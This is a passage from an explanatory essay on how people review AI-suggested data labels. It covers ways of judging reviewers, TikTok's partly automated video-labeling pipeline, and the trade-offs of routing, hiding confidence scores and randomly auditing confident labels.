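Another of their examples shows that a good outcome-graded score can be a poor guide to final accuracy. An AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let people recognize exactly when it is right. Avery is 80% accurate alone and Blake 50%. Both accept only the AI's right answers and label the other images themselves, so both rely on it almost perfectly, yet Avery ends with 82% accuracy and Blake with 55%. When there are more than two labels, a person can reject a wrong label and still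 choose another wrong one, which is why c in the formula counts corrections.

The strategy-graded standard has its own difficulty, because its verdict depends on which information counts. The reviewer could judge how likely the AI is to be right from its record, the details of the item, or the label it suggests. The label would be useful if the AI is rarely wrong when it says "inaccurate". Accepting the Danube label was a reasonable bet based on the percentage alone, but the sentence was also on the screen, and she could have read it in a few seconds.

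Under the cost formula, skipping a check was reasonable if the expected gain from the best check available to the reviewer was smaller than the effort it required. For a reviewer with c = 0.6 and f = 0.05, accepting labels at 95% is the right policy. If she has a map open beside the sentence, checking takes little effort and can increase the number of correct labels even at 95%, so accepting the label unread is much harder to defend.

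Guo and colleagues add that a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show the size of a mistake. A person loses little on average by following the AI when its answer is about as likely to be right as her own, and much more when her own is far more likely to be right. Under the outcome-graded standard, both count as the same error.

It is fairer to judge or train a reviewer by the information she had than by whether each label turned out to be right. If a manager penalizes her for every wrong label she accepts, she will start to overturn right ones. Outcomes are better for judging a dataset, and they are also needed to judge the reviewer fairly, because the claim that labels marked 95% are right 95% of the time can't be relied on until someone has counted how many were wrong.

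### A system that accepts confident labels

TikTok combines the two policies. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company labels about 200,000 videos a day for problems such as clickbait and sexually suggestive content. TikTok uses the labels to measure how common these problems are and to train smaller models that monitor the platform. It has a separate process for deciding whether to hide or remove a video.

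An AI model estimates the probability that a video breaks a rule. Where the rules are clear, the system accepts the label "violation" above an upper threshold and "no violation" below a lower one. A person reviews the videos in between. If that person agrees with the AI, the label stands; otherwise, a second person casts the deciding vote. For more subjective problems, two people used to label each video, and the AI now replaces one of them.

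Chen and colleagues wanted to save as much human labor as possible while keeping quality at least as high as people achieve alone. They report that labor fell by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotions. The quality standard was not demanding. People's labels for sexually suggestive content had an F1 score of only 0.73, and Chen and colleagues describe manual labels as inaccurate and inconsistent.

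They considered replacing more of the people with AI voters but decided against it because a second or third model often gave the same label as the first, which defeats the purpose of a majority vote. They don't say how often this happened, but the reasoning matches the earlier arithmetic of copied votes.

When a simpler model labeled the sexually suggestive content and passed the cases it was unsure about to a more elaborate model, accuracy reached 82.4%, compared with 71.0% and 79.0% for the two models alone. The second model could look up examples, reread difficult rules and enlarge parts of the picture, so it added new information rather than just a second opinion.

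A threshold that works on average can still fail for some videos. The more elaborate model's F1 score for sexually suggestive content ranged from 72.4 to 79.1 across the five largest language groups, and in the weakest group it wrongly flagged 13.2% of acceptable videos. The same confidence may therefore correspond to a lower q in one language than in another. Chen and colleagues say they would need a broader audit before letting the system accept more labels automatically.

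### Four design choices and their evidence

One option is to show how many people voted and whether they worked independently, as in "4 of 5, after seeing the AI's suggestion". Readers could then tell a 4–1 vote from an 8–2 vote, which they can't do from "80%" alone. The argument for showing the count is mostly arithmetical, since neither the used-car experiment nor Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment with AI panels compared a count with a percentage. Noting that the votes weren't independent may not help much, since people can treat dependent sources as independent even after a warning.

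It may be better to calculate how often similar labels have been right and show the reviewer that figure. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites work in which such estimates helped people tell right advice from wrong, although confidence scores had no significant effect on average in the meta-analysis.

Another option is to hide the percentage until the reviewer has answered. The closest evidence, from experiments that hid an AI's suggestion, is discouraging. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment on re-arrest, people who made their own prediction first were not clearly more accurate than those who saw the AI's prediction immediately. Neither Buçinca and colleagues nor Kokje and colleagues found a significant gain in overall accuracy.

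Hiding the number also keeps earlier votes from influencing the reviewer's answer, so her answer adds more evidence to those votes. On items with known labels, her first answers show how often she would reject wrong labels and right ones without help. But she must answer every item herself, which makes sense only for items the team has already decided to check.

Sending only low-agreement items to people is the best-supported approach. It follows directly from the formula, and in the fact-checking experiment it raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues found that a range of cut-offs below 74% improved on the AI alone, so the exact choice wasn't critical. But a cut-off helps only if people are more accurate than the AI on the items below it, and it leaves the AI's mistakes above it uncorrected.

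The remaining option is to audit a random sample of the high-agreement items. It is the only one of the four that can find confident shared errors, such as a wrong river that every labeler and every model accepts. Counts would show that a large majority agreed. Hiding the percentage doesn't help if no reviewer sees the item, and routing deliberately excludes such items from review. The sample has to be random because selecting suspicious items requires a warning sign, which a confident shared error may not have.

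Little direct evidence shows how well such audits work in labeling. TikTok's quality checkers sample automatically accepted labels at the same rate as human ones, but Chen and colleagues give no error rate from these samples. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of payment reviews for the US food-assistance program SNAP, supports the principle. Some types of error are undetectable to the AI, but ordinary review can find errors in cases the AI hasn't flagged. When the AI flagged only 60% of the detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached the target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 did so by adding ordinary review.

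The fact-checking experiment gives an idea of how large the audit sample needs to be. About 125 of the 1,638 labels above its cut-off (7.6%) were wrong. A random sample of 100 would contain about eight wrong labels, and the team could conclude only that roughly 4% to 15% of such labels were wrong. A sample of 400 would narrow the range to about 5% to 11%. The audit is mainly useful for measuring q and revealing patterns, such as a cluster of mistakes about rivers, that the team can then look for in the rest of the dataset. It would correct few errors directly.

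An audit also needs a better check than ordinary review. If 190 of 200 labels are right and the auditor has c = 0.6 and f = 0.05, she will flag about 6 of the 10 wrong labels and 9 or 10 of the right ones. The error rate will seem to be nearly 8% instead of 5%, and most of the labels she flags will be correct. She should compare each label with a source that doesn't share the voters' beliefs, such as a map, and have a second person confirm any change. This is practical for a few hundred items, and the results would also give reviewers the feedback that most of the experiments lacked.
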